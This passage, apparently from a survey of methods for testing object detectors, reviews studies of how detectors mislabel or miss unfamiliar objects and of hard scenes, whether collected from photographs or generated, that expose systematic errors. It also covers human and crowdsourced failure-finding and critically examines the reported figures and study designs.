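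Sarkar and colleagues attribute the zebra error to how a detector represents objects internally. During training, examples of each known category form a cluster, and an unfamiliar object that lands near a cluster gets that cluster's label. They show that even OpenDet, a detector designed to recognise unknown objects, labels a zebra "horse". To fix this, they arrange the clusters by the meanings of the category names, as CLIP represents them, and push the clusters apart, and their detector then labels the same zebra "unknown".

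### Near, far and farther objects

To find out how much closeness matters, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, sorted unfamiliar objects by their distance from the known categories. They started with an existing test that ran detectors on images supposedly containing no known objects, so that any box a detector drew would be wrong. But many of the images contained objects that a detector trained on PASCAL VOC should find, including people or parts of people in 106 images and dining tables in 142. The researchers removed such images, first using the labels and then by checking each remaining image.

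For detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, they listed the COCO and Open Images categories that seemed close in meaning or appearance to a VOC category. They put images containing these categories in the "near" set and the remaining images in the "far" set. They also added new images to both sets and checked each image by eye.

| Known category | Near categories |
|---|---|
| Horse | Zebra |
| Cat | Jaguar, leopard, cheetah |
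| Dog | Bear, fox |
| Couch | Bed |
| Television | Laptop, tablet computer |
| Chair | Bench |
| Dining table | Spoon, fork, cup, bowl, apple and other things found on tables |

The list mixes objects that are close to the detector's categories in meaning, looks or surroundings. A spoon, for example, is close to a dining table only because people keep spoons near tables. The results therefore can't show which kind of closeness matters most.

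The "farther" set tested detectors trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, again using everyday pictures from COCO and Open Images. These pictures had lower CLIP similarity to the driving scenes than the near and far images had to PASCAL VOC. But the training data, known categories and type of scene changed along with the distance, so comparing near with far isolates the effect of distance better. The six sets contain 7,767 images in total.

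Montoya and colleagues tested YOLOv8, RT-DETR and two versions of Faster R-CNN, one of which had extra training to recognise unfamiliar objects (VOS). They discarded boxes below the confidence threshold that gave each detector its best mAP on familiar images. They then applied about a dozen methods that use the detector's scores or internal features to flag a box as "unknown". They set each method to leave 95 per cent of boxes on known objects unflagged.

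An unfamiliar object can therefore have one of three outcomes: the detector boxes it and the method flags the box, the detector boxes it and the box keeps a known label, or no box overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5. The study's main new measure is the share of unfamiliar objects left with a known label. This table gives that share for whichever method left the most wrong labels in place, which is close to the share a user would see without flagging.

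| Detector | COCO near | COCO far | COCO farther | Open Images near | Open Images far | Open Images farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 44.6% | 20.6% | 4.3% | 35.0% | 12.7% | 3.7% |
| Faster R-CNN (VOS) | 50.0% | 22.6% | 5.4% | 37.3% | 13.8% | 5.9% |
| YOLOv8 | 43.6% | 23.2% | 5.3% | 34.3% | 15.9% | 5.0% |
| RT-DETR | 23.8% | 7.5% | 28.6% | 31.7% | 16.4% | 20.6% |

Every detector gave known labels to near objects about two to three times as often as to far ones. The method flagged nothing for the VOS version of Faster R-CNN, so the objects without a known label had no adequate box. These made up 50 per cent of the near COCO objects and 77 per cent of the far ones.

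Montoya and colleagues conclude that near objects are easier to localise but more often mistaken for a known category. Without flagging, these two findings are the same, because a detector that can return only known labels mislabels every unfamiliar object it boxes. Flagging methods make it possible to separate them. GEN, one of the better methods for the VOS detector, flagged 27.8 per cent of near COCO objects and left 15.9 per cent with a known label. For far objects, the figures were 12.7 and 8.0 per cent. GEN thus flagged 64 per cent of the near objects that the detector boxed and 61 per cent of the far ones. On Open Images, it flagged 46 per cent of the boxed near objects and 56 per cent of the far ones. Near objects therefore get more wrong labels mainly because the detector boxes more of them, and only partly, if at all, because their wrong labels are harder to recognise.

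The older measures don't show this pattern because they are calculated only from the boxes a detector returns. One of them, AUROC, is the chance that a method rates a random known object as more familiar than a random wrong box, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The VOS detector's own flagging method scored 90.0 per cent on the near COCO set and 89.1 per cent on the far one. In one of the older tests, Faster R-CNN returned no box on 59 per cent of the images, and those images did not affect the score.

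RT-DETR is an exception to the trend for farther objects. After training on driving scenes, it gave known labels to 28.6 per cent of the COCO objects, a higher share than for the near set. This result is not visible in the paper's averages over detectors. But the wrong labels were easy to catch. One flagging method reduced them to 0.2 per cent and correctly flagged 25.0 per cent of the objects.

Objects close to the detector's known categories tend to expose different failures from objects far from them. A zebra looks enough like a horse for "horse" to pass the threshold, so the detector gives it the wrong label, sometimes with high confidence. The study doesn't report how confident the wrong labels were. With a more distant object, every known category more often falls below the threshold, and the detector returns nothing. A tester who looks only at the boxes on the screen will notice the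 mislabeled zebra but may overlook the object without a box, so it is important to draw the expected boxes first.

### Why a detector returns nothing

A detector can locate an object and still not output a box for it. The *NEST* paper traced what happened to 15,704 objects from 60 COCO categories that its detector had not been trained on. The detector had been trained on the 20 PASCAL categories. It produced many candidate boxes per image and kept 100 of them.

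With only the known labels available, candidate boxes covered 67.3 per cent of the unfamiliar objects, and each object got whichever known label scored highest. For trucks, this was "car" in 66 per cent of cases. Montoya and colleagues found lower shares, from 7.5 to 50.0 per cent, on COCO images with detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, but they used other detectors and discarded boxes below a confidence threshold. Some of the missing boxes in their study may therefore have existed with low confidence. A tester who gets no box can check for this by lowering the threshold and running the same image again.

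Zhang and colleagues then gave the detector an "unknown" output. The share of unfamiliar objects with a known label fell to 0.4 per cent, but only 0.5 per cent of the objects appeared among the final 100 boxes with the label "unknown". Another 61.1 per cent had a suitable box that the detector dropped because of the order in which it selected boxes. Patches of background had a median "unknown" score of 0.84, against 0.69 for unfamiliar objects, so they took most of the 100 places. This makes sense, because an unfamiliar object such as a zebra resembles a horse, while a wall resembles none of the known categories.

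Reversing the order alone raised the share of unfamiliar objects found to 37.6 per cent. NEST instead trains a small extra component to predict how well a box fits an object of any kind, and keeps the 100 boxes with the best predicted fit. This raised the share to 43.5 per cent. Its mAP on known categories was 62.4, compared with 63.3 for the version without a "not known" output.

Across three benchmarks, NEST found between 29.8 and 43.5 per cent of unfamiliar objects, compared with 13.2 to 31.9 per cent for the best earlier detector in each test. Part of the gain comes from using more of the 100 boxes for unknown objects. With the same number of such boxes as each rival, NEST still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many objects. But this measure does not penalise "unknown" boxes on walls or shadows, and Eva could hardly show a learner dozens of boxes per photograph.

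NEST also assigns each unfamiliar object to a group such as "animal" or "furniture". With 60 of COCO's 80 categories known, it assigned the right group to 49.5 per cent of the unfamiliar objects it detected, compared with 45.4 per cent for the best of four existing methods. NEST detected and correctly grouped 26.7 per cent of all unfamiliar objects.

### Checking a label with a second model

In *SAM3-O2D2*, Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026) check for wrong labels with a second model, SAM 3, which finds objects named in a text prompt. If a detector labels an object "cow", their program gives SAM 3 the same image and the prompt "cow". The program keeps the label if SAM 3 returns a box with high enough confidence that overlaps the detector's box with an IoU of at least 0.2. Otherwise, it flags the object as unfamiliar. For example, when the detector labels an elephant "cow", SAM 3 returns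 no cow, so the program flags the elephant.

The experiments set the confidence limit so that 95 per cent of the boxes on images of known categories passed, then measured how many boxes on unfamiliar objects also passed. The main comparison is with RONIN, an earlier method that redraws the object with an image generator and checks how much it changes.

| Known categories | Unfamiliar images | SAM3-O2D2 | RONIN |
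|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | COCO | 6.6% | 25.4% |
| PASCAL VOC | Open Images | 16.5% | 18.9% |
| BDD100K | COCO | 4.6% | 26.0% |
| BDD100K | Open Images | 5.0% | 23.3% |

Some of the passes on Open Images were correct. In one image, SAM 3 confirmed a bottle that was there, although the test assumed the image contained no known objects. Montoya and colleagues had found the same fault in the older test. A more realistic test used the full COCO validation set, where known and unknown objects appear in the same image. In that test, 16.2 per cent of the unknown objects passed, compared with 51.2 per cent for RONIN.

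Small objects were harder to check. With PASCAL VOC and COCO, 21.7 per cent of small unfamiliar objects passed the check, compared with 3.7 per cent of large ones. The check takes about a tenth of a second per image on a data-centre graphics card.

SAM3-O2D2 can only check boxes that the detector has already drawn. In the unfamiliar test sets, the detector returned no box on between 37 and 76 per cent of the images, depending on its training and the collection, which left SAM3-O2D2 with nothing to check on those images. SAM3-O2D2 addresses the wrong labels that are typical of objects close to the detector's categories, while NEST also recovers objects that would otherwise have no box.

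### When the user supplies the category names

An open-vocabulary detector takes its category names from the user, so Eva could type "taxi". Checking whether a label is on the list, which explained most failures in the fAIlureNotes trial, would no longer apply. The limits of the detector's competence depend on how precisely it connects a phrase with what is in the picture.

This changes which test images are useful. If Eva types "taxi" and the model boxes the taxi, it may be recognising taxis, or it may box any car when given that word. She can check by using the same prompt on a picture of ordinary cars, where a good model should return nothing. She wouldn't need this second picture with a fixed label set, because the model could never answer "taxi".

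The SAM3-O2D2 results give some indication of how often SAM 3 wrongly accepts such near-miss prompts. Each wrong prompt was a name that another detector had already given to the object, so it was at least plausible. In the tests above, SAM 3 accepted between 5 and 17 per cent of these names, at a limit chosen to keep most correct ones. For example, it accepted "potted plant" for a pineapple. It also made the opposite error, returning nothing for "chair" when the picture showed an armchair, which PASCAL VOC counts as a chair. Görnhardt and colleagues used broad names from standard label sets, so SAM 3 may accept more wrong names when the categories are closer, such as "taxi" and "police car".

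Text prompts also don't help with objects that nobody thinks to name. Zhang and colleagues make this point when they contrast text-prompted detectors with NEST, which isn't given names for the unknown objects. A person can type "bottle" to find a bottle, but for a driver assistance system, someone would need to list in advance every animal and piece of debris that might appear on a road.

### Predicting which categories a model will confuse

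No tester can try every neighbour, and the Guide rule covers only those related by meaning. A language model might make better suggestions, since its training text describes what things look like and where they are found. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) tried something similar in *HiBug2*.

Their tool first has GPT describe a set of test images by attributes such as colour, pose and background, and then finds combinations on which a vision model does badly. It also has two methods for predicting failures that the test images don't include. One takes a combination already known to cause errors and replaces one attribute value with the most similar alternative. The other gives GPT the list of attributes and a few examples, without any results from the model under test, and asks it to describe images that blur the boundary between closely related categories.

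Chen and colleagues tested the predictions on ResNet18, an image classifier, using five kinds of bear. A typical error was confusing white teddy bears with polar bears. Each method produced 100 descriptions. On images that fitted GPT's descriptions, the classifier's performance was 18.4 per cent below its overall level, compared with 7.6 per cent for the descriptions made by replacing values. GPT's general knowledge predicted these confusions better than small changes to known failures did. The comparison would be more convincing with a third set of descriptions chosen at random, because any narrow description may select unusual images.

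The result applies only to classifiers. For the object detector YOLOv8, the researchers instructed GPT to describe images likely to cause misplaced boxes or hide part of an object, and the only categories were cars and pedestrians. Performance was 18.0 per cent lower on GPT's descriptions and 64.6 per cent lower on those made by replacing values. (The paper's introduction credits the 64.6 per cent to classifiers, but the results table lists it under object detection.)

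One list of confusable categories may not suit every model. Chen and colleagues compared the tenth of attribute combinations on which each model did worst, and found an overlap of 86 per cent among four detectors but 31 per cent among three classifiers. They attribute the detectors' shared failures to the difficulty of the task, and the classifiers' more varied failures to differences in training data. Confusing a goat with a cow is a classification error, even when a detector makes it, so it may also depend on the training images. A tester could use a language model to propose such pairs, but would have to try them on the detector being tested.

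## Hard scenes, collected and generated

A detector that finds cars in ordinary photographs may miss a car covered in snow, or label a car "boat" when another car partly hides it. Testers can search existing photographs for such hard scenes or generate them. Existing photographs show real scenes, but testers can't get another photograph of the same street with the car turned by 10 degrees. A program can generate that image, though it may look unlike a real photograph.

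### Photographs that fooled one detector

In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 7,934 unaltered photographs that a detector got wrong with high confidence. They ran EfficientDet-D7, a strong detector at the time that used COCO's labels, on the 1.9 million training images of Open Images. They kept an image if the detector drew a box with a confidence above 0.8 that had the wrong label or matched no labelled object. They did not select images for missed objects because detectors miss objects so often, especially in crowded scenes.

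This search produced 43,860 images. Five people then checked whether each one showed a real detector error and whether the object was clear, unobstructed and not just a picture of the object. Only 18.1 per cent of the images passed. Some of the rest may show real errors on blurred or hidden objects, but a program that only compared boxes with labels would have overstated the number of clear mistakes.

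Many of the errors involve categories that look alike. The detector labelled a shark "airplane", a coin "clock" and a moth "umbrella". This table gives mAP for six of the seven detectors tested. The last column excludes boxes on objects outside COCO's 80 categories.

| Detector | COCO | Collected photographs | Ignoring objects outside COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |
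| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |

EfficientDet-D7 lost 74.5 per cent of its score. The score nearly doubles in the last column, an improvement Lau and colleagues call slight, so much of the loss comes from objects the detector had no label for. Faster R-CNN even scored a little higher in that column than on COCO. The photographs are easy in other ways, with about 1.3 labelled objects each, compared with seven in COCO. These scores date from 2021, and newer detectors may do better.

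### Why the chosen detector looks worst

Choosing images because one detector failed on them exaggerates that detector's weakness. Suppose detectors A and B each fail on 100 of the same 1,000 photographs, and both fail on 40 of them. A tester who keeps only the 100 that A got wrong will find that A fails on all of them and B on 40, although the two failed equally often on the full set.

The collected photographs were selected using EfficientDet-D7's errors. D7 beats the smaller D4 by 4.1 points on COCO but trails it by 1.4 on these photographs. Lau and colleagues conclude that a more accurate detector isn't necessarily more robust, but the selection alone could explain this reversal. The other detectors are better evidence, because they weren't used to choose the images yet still lost between 36 and 72 per cent of their COCO scores. Their losses may still be inflated, because they were trained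 on the same COCO photographs as D7 and probably share some of its errors.

Collections for classifiers have the same problem. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how the makers of ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs, deleted every image that the classifier ResNet-50 labelled correctly or mislabelled with low confidence.

A tester can still use such a collection to find a possible failure group, but needs fresh images to measure the failure rate. If Eva sees that the detector has labelled a shark "airplane", she should gather more shark photographs before looking at the detector's results on them.

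### Photographs chosen by keyword

For *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose images by keyword instead of by a detector's errors. They searched the web for combinations such as "cartoon + dog + car" and drew boxes around objects from COCO's 80 categories. The resulting 6,782 images show bad weather, paintings, handicrafts such as toys and origami, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. All scores in the table are mAP.

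| Detector | COCO | Weather | Painting | Handicraft | Cartoon | Tattoo | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 25.1 | 23.3 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 35.9 | 24.0 | 22.1 | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 30.0 | 23.9 | 15.7 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

DETR, the detector Eva is testing, keeps 71 per cent of its COCO score in bad weather and 21 per cent on sketches. Her learners will probably photograph rainy scenes more often than tattoos, though some will photograph toys and murals. Part of the loss in bad weather comes from the photographs showing different objects and places from those in COCO.

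Detectors with higher COCO scores tend to do better on these images too, by about 0.45 points for every point on COCO. Mao and colleagues subtract this trend to get what they call effective robustness:

$$\text{ER} = \text{mAP}_{\text{COCO-O}} - 0.45 \times \text{mAP}_{\text{COCO}}$$

DETR averages 17.1 over the six groups, so its effective robustness is 17.1 − 18.9, or −1.8. Replacing Faster R-CNN's image-processing network, ResNet-50, with the newer PVTv2-B2 raises its effective robustness from −0.4 to 4.3. Changing the later components makes little difference, much as Michaelis and colleagues found with artificial corruptions.

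EVA, a very large model trained on much more data than COCO, came first in a 2023 ranking of 53 leading detectors. Mao and colleagues warn that such models may have seen pictures like the test images, such as cartoons and sketches, during training. If so, a high score is weaker evidence that they can handle kinds of image they haven't seen.

### An elephant pasted into a living room

In collected photographs, the objects, lighting and viewpoint all change together. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, kept the scene fixed and added one object, an elephant cut from a COCO photograph and pasted at different places in a picture of a living room. The detector, a version of Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 43 on COCO, missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it "chair" in one. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book, and changed a chair's label to "couch".

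To measure how a pasted object affects the detection of other objects, the researchers moved it across each of 29 images in steps of five pixels. They compared the boxes on the original objects before and after pasting, and counted a position as affected if the average overlap fell below 0.5. A missing box or a changed label lowered the average.

| Positions included | Share affected |
|---|---|
| All | 20.6% |
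| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original box | 6.7% |
| Pasted object covers none of the original boxes | 4.5% |

Most of the failures therefore came from covering objects, which would make them harder for people to recognise too. The remaining 4.5 per cent is more surprising. A tester who adds an elephant will look at the elephant, and could easily overlook that the detector no longer detects a cup on the other side of the room.

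Rosenfeld and colleagues think detectors mix information from an object with information from its surroundings. In one photograph, the detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". The label stayed the same when the researchers blacked out everything outside the cat's bounding box, but it changed to "cat" when they also blacked out everything inside the box except the cat. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog".

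Lau and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When they replaced the backgrounds of objects with six others, such as a beach or a forest, the detector's confidence changed little on average. But their backgrounds contained nothing the detector recognised, while the living room was full of other objects. An average can also hide a few large changes.

Pasted objects have sharp edges that real photographs rarely contain, and these edges might make the detector miss the object. A useful control would be to paste the same elephant into a picture of a savannah. If the detector missed it there too, the living room would probably not be the cause.

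### Turning the object and moving the camera

A cut-out always shows the same side of an object. With a three-dimensional model, a program can turn the object, move the camera and change the light. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2022) built *3DB*, a tool for doing this. The user supplies models and backgrounds and chooses which properties may vary, and the tool renders combinations and records the results. It supports detectors, but the researchers' experiments used the image classifier ResNet-18.

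Researchers placed a coffee mug in 408 settings. The classifier recognised it best in front of skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, where people usually use mugs. Clutter may explain this, since accuracy tended to fall as the number of edges in the background rose. Some failures depended on a combination of changes. For example, the classifier recognised an enlarged orange in most settings but not in front of one well-lit mountain landscape. A tester who changed only the size or only the background could have missed this failure.

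The mug was a poor choice for such detailed tests. Even on a plain white background, the classifier recognised the rendered mug only 13.4 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for mugs in real photographs. Some of the apparent effects of the setting may therefore be due to the mug being hard to recognise in any setting.

### Cars of a chosen type, colour and angle

Good three-dimensional models take a lot of work to make. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2023) avoids them by chaining several image-generating models. SCROD starts with a photograph of a car from the side and cuts the car out. One model repaints the car in a new colour while keeping its outlines, and another predicts how it would look from a different angle. The program then sets the car's size and position, and a final model fills in the street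 around it.

SCROD makes 16 images for each combination of settings, each from a different random starting point, so that a single odd picture doesn't count as a pattern. The detector FCOS labelled a purple coupé "suitcase" in all 16 images at an angle of −80 degrees and "car" in all 16 at −70 degrees. RetinaNet labelled an orange Smart car "truck" or "bus" until the researchers changed its colour to black. Such narrow failures are hard to find by hand. They are also easy to overinterpret. The FCOS result, for example, doesn't mean that the detector has trouble with coupés in general.

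SCROD can show only one car at a time. In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) present its successor, which places two cars on an overhead map and calculates how each would look to a driver. A car's apparent angle depends on its position as well as its heading, because a driver sees more of the side of a car that is off to the right. They made 1,200 scenes with nine images each.

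A scene's score is one minus the median confidence of the best "car" box across the nine images. A median confidence of 0.68 gives a score of 32 per cent, and lower scores are better. The scores are averages at an IoU of 0.5.

| Detector | COCO mAP | All scenes | Coupé | Saloon | SUV | Smart car | Sports car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 | 25.0 | 28.5 | 31.5 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
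| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 | 15.9 | 18.4 | 15.4 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| Faster R-CNN (V2) | 46.7 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 11.8 | 14.6 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 | 37.7 | 44.8 | 36.2 | 48.7 | 48.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 | 42.9 | 51.6 | 43.2 | 52.1 | 57.0 |

Sports cars were the hardest type for four of the five detectors. Boreiko and colleagues stress that YOLOv5x6 has the best COCO score but does worse here than Faster R-CNN. However, their measure doesn't distinguish a missed car from one detected with modest confidence. A correct box with a confidence of 0.6 adds 40 points to a scene's score, although most users would keep that box. If YOLOv5x6 gives lower confidences, part of the gap is due to that and not to missed cars.

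### Searching for an appearance that causes failure

SCROD tries combinations of settings one by one. *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, 2020) instead uses the detector's errors to guide the search. Its program removes an object from a photograph, fills the hole and redraws the object with the same shape but a new appearance. It then adjusts the appearance in ten small steps, each chosen to make the detector YOLOv3 do worse.

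Without limits, this search would soon produce a meaningless smear. The program therefore describes each part *k* of the object by a list of numbers $V_k$, which has to be a weighted mixture of the same part in *n* real objects of that category:

$$V_k = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_k^j V_k^{(j)}, \qquad \alpha_k^j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_k^j = 1$$

A redrawn dog could combine the head of one dog with the coat of another, but each part stays within the range of the example dogs.

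On about 37,000 images, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell 18.8 points, from 81.2 to 62.4, when the program changed the appearance of one object per image. The paper's summary reports a drop of more than 20 points for this change, but the drop reached 21.7 only when the program could also change the object's position and size. With two altered objects, mAP fell to 46.5. The images came from COCO's training set, which explains the high starting score. The altered images were compared with untouched photographs, so the loss also includes any damage from removing and redrawing an object.

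Shetty and colleagues also report that confidence dropped for 59 per cent of the other objects in the image. They count any drop, however small, and a harmless random change would lower confidence about half the time, so the effect on other objects is weaker than it sounds.

Some failures came from camouflage, such as a frisbee that took on the colours behind it, and others came from context. YOLOv3 labelled a dog near real sheep "sheep" after the program had turned the dog white. The method requires access to the detector's internal calculations, so Eva couldn't use it on a detector she can reach only through a web page.

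### Learning readable rules from scene programs

The methods so far return individual failures, and a person has to work out what those failures have in common. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, had a program describe what failures have in common.

A tester first describes a type of scene in Scenic, a programming language designed for this purpose. One of the four scenes has a car driving across a striped traffic island. Its Scenic program fixes the camera, places the car 5 to 20 metres away, turns it by up to 90 degrees either way, and sets a time between 6:00 and 18:00. It also randomises the weather and the car's colour and model. The video game *Grand Theft Auto V* then renders each scene and supplies the exact bounding boxes.

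The researchers ran SqueezeDet, a small detector for driving that they had trained on 10,000 other images from the game. They marked each image as correct if its F1 score was above 0.8:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct boxes}}{2 \times \text{correct boxes} + \text{false boxes} + \text{missed objects}}$$

The standard is more lenient for crowded scenes. With one car, a single extra box lowers the score to 2/3, so the image fails. With four cars, the image passes even if the detector misses one, because the score is 6/7, or 0.86.

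Each image now has a short description, with details such as time, weather, distance and car model, and a verdict. Using 950 images per scene, the researchers looked for rules that predict the verdict from the description. One method, a decision tree, repeatedly splits the images with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car is more than 11 metres away. Another, called "anchors", starts from one image and searches for a few conditions under which the verdict is nearly always the same. The anchors method takes many trials, so they ran it on a fast statistical model of the detector's verdicts instead of rendering every scene. They also tried both methods with extra information about the detector's internal activity.

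They tested the success rules on another 950 images. For the failure rules, they added the conditions to the Scenic program and rendered 500 new images. This table shows the best rule of each kind.

| Scene | Correct overall | Correct under success rule | Incorrect overall | Incorrect under failure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crossing a traffic island | 65.3% | 89.4% | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 72.3% | 82.3% | 27.7% | 44.9% |
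| Three cars merging, with sun glare | 61.7% | 79.4% | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| One car cutting in, another oncoming | 89.6% | 96.2% | 10.4% | 57.3% |

For the traffic island, the success rule amounts to the car being more than about 11 metres away. The failure rule requires a Pranger model car that is within 8.84 metres and beyond a certain line on the map. A tester could miss this kind of error because most people would expect a nearby car to be easier to detect. These conditions come from the results of the detector being tested, whereas the Challenge rule in fAIlureNotes gives every user darkness or clutter as a suggestion.

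The failure rule covers only a small share of the failures. The game offers 14 vehicle models, so about 7 per cent of the scenes show a Pranger. Even if the rule covered all of those scenes, it would account for only about 6 of the 34.7 percentage points of failure. Kim and colleagues report that their failure rules caught very few of the failures in the test images. They also say that this rule covers 69 per cent of the "feature space". That can't be a share of scenes, because failures under the rule alone would then make up 60 per cent of all images.

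The failure rule for the fourth scene names three vehicle models and sets limits on three colour values. The rule is easy to read but hardly explains the failures. Testers can still use it to find harder scenes, since applying it raised the failure rate on new images from 10.4 to 57.3 per cent. The published figures are slightly inflated because each is the best of four attempts.

At the junction, the game added unrequested pedestrians, which the detector often labelled "car". Failure rules can use only what the description records, and it had no entry for pedestrians. This may be why the best rule there reached only 44.9 per cent.

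### Whether a generated failure is real

When a detector fails on a generated image, the problem may be in the image itself. The object may no longer match its label, or the image may contain flaws that no camera would produce.

To check the labels, Shetty and colleagues showed each of 250 real and 250 altered objects to three observers and asked whether the object in the box belonged to the named category. The majority said yes for 99 per cent of the real objects and 93 per cent of the altered ones. Observers also rated how typical each object looked, from 1 to 5. Most real objects scored 4 or 5, while most altered ones scored between 2 and 3.

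The 93 per cent figure is reassuring but has two weaknesses. The box showed people where to look, which made a camouflaged frisbee much easier for them to find than for the detector. Bad images are also likely to be concentrated among the detector's failures. Suppose the detector fails on 35 of 100 altered objects, including all seven that no longer match their labels. A fifth of the apparent failures would then be caused by bad images.

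Leclerc and colleagues tested realism most directly. For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then rebuilt them in a real room with real objects, using a phone app to help match the position and angle. The classifier's results on the photograph and the rendering agreed in 85 per cent of cases. Unrelated results would agree half the time, because half the chosen scenes were successes and half were failures. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer.

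Evidence for the generated cars is weaker, because the SCROD paper reports no human study. Boreiko and colleagues argue that an error specific to one detector can't be caused by the image, because the other detectors recognise the car. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since a flaw in an image could cause one detector to fail and not another. The same argument makes some of their images suspect, because all five detectors got a black sports car, turned by 90 degrees on a blue background, wrong in at least 83 per cent of images.

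Boreiko and colleagues used programs to check that the cars in the two-car scenes kept their outlines and that the requested road, colours and car types were present. They also compared the effect of one car hiding another in generated scenes and in images made by sliding one cut-out car over another in real photographs. The detectors ranked in almost the same order in both, with a correlation of 0.91. The comparison covered only side views, and it doesn't show whether the effects of colour or viewing angle carry over to real streets.

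In the scene programs, the game supplies exact boxes, so wrong labels are less of a concern, but realism matters more. The detector learned from the same game, so its trouble with nearby Prangers is weak evidence that a detector trained on images of real roads would have the same trouble. To check a rule like this, a tester could photograph real vehicles at 8 and 12 metres, or look for similar pictures in a large collection, as AdaVision does.

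### Checks from a 2026 search on vision-language models

*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) builds such checks into the search. The program alters the image, the wording or both, and looks for wrong answers from eight vision-language models, which take an image and text and return an answer. An altered question may have a different right answer, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a failure.

Another vision-language model judges each apparent failure. It first checks whether the original answer still holds, without access to the tested model's answer, and then checks whether the tested model was wrong. The judge confirmed 81.7 per cent of the apparent failures, and people who reviewed a sample of the confirmed failures agreed with between 88.8 and 94.6 per cent of them. Counting every changed answer would therefore have inflated the total considerably.

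The program converts an image into a grid of codes, replaces some of the codes and converts the grid back. Conversion alone can alter colours or small details, so Duan and colleagues also convert the original image to codes and back without replacing any, and use the result as their baseline. The study of redrawn objects could have used the same control by redrawing each object with its original appearance.

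To show that a failure needs both changes, VLTest compares four versions: the baseline, the altered image with the original text, the original image with the altered text, and both changes together. A failure counts only if the model answers the first three correctly and fails on the fourth. In the main experiments, this happened in 91 to 197 of every 1,000 tests that combined both changes, depending on the model and task. Because these tests came from a search for failures, the figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

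Even then, the failure may be only the sum of the two changes' separate effects. Suppose the model's preference for the right answer is 2.0 at baseline, 0.8 with the altered image and 0.9 with the altered text. The losses are 1.2 and 1.1, so together they would lower the preference to −0.3, and the model would be expected to fail. If each loss were only 0.8, the expected preference would be 0.4, and a failure would mean that the changes had done more harm together than their separate losses predict. By this test, 16.5 per cent of the combined failures with available scores showed this extra harm.

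Eva can use the same design for darkness and blur. She runs DETR on the original photograph, a darker copy, a blurred copy and a copy that is both darker and blurred. If DETR finds the car in the first three but misses it in the last, and a colleague can still see it there, the combination caused the miss. With an open-vocabulary detector, she could also vary the wording, such as replacing "taxi" with "cab". If she uses an image generator to make the changes, she should first run the original through it without requesting any changes and use the result as her baseline.

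## Studies of people looking for detector failures

A search program can try only the settings, categories or photographs its designers gave it, while a person can think of others, such as a stop sign plastered with snow. But people may keep looking where they expect failures and miss those elsewhere. Researchers have tried paying people for finding failures, suggesting images to them and letting them alter a scene by hand. Some have also measured whether this help works.

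### Paying for confident errors

Organisations often ask a person to check a model's label only when the model's confidence is low, as Aroyo and Paritosh describe, so nobody checks its high-confidence errors. Attenberg and colleagues designed Beat the Machine to find such errors in a model that flagged web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers could avoid those pages. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech. If the model is right about 95 per cent of both hateful and harmless pages, a checker has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the model passed as harmless. Those pages will also include about 1,000 harmless ones that the model flagged.

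Researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to submit web pages that a model would misclassify. The first version of the task paid one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error. Workers had to wait minutes or hours for a human to judge their pages, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The second version showed the model's classification immediately. Workers then looked for easy errors, which were harmless pages that the model flagged, and some submitted random pages and always disagreed with the model.

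The final version had separate tasks for hateful pages that the model passed and harmless pages that it flagged. It also tied the bonus to the model's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents for an error that the model made with nearly 100 per cent confidence, and proportionally less for one made with 75 per cent. They also received a small bonus for a page that the model classified correctly but with low confidence.

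The study compared the workers' submissions with the company's usual check, in which people inspect equal numbers of random pages from each band of confidence. For the hate speech model, 9 per cent of the pages inspected in the usual check were errors, compared with 27 per cent of the workers' submissions. For a second model, which flagged adult content, the figures were 16 per cent and just over 25 per cent. A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the model had classified as harmless with 100 per cent confidence. Most errors from the usual check were pages the model had classified with low confidence.

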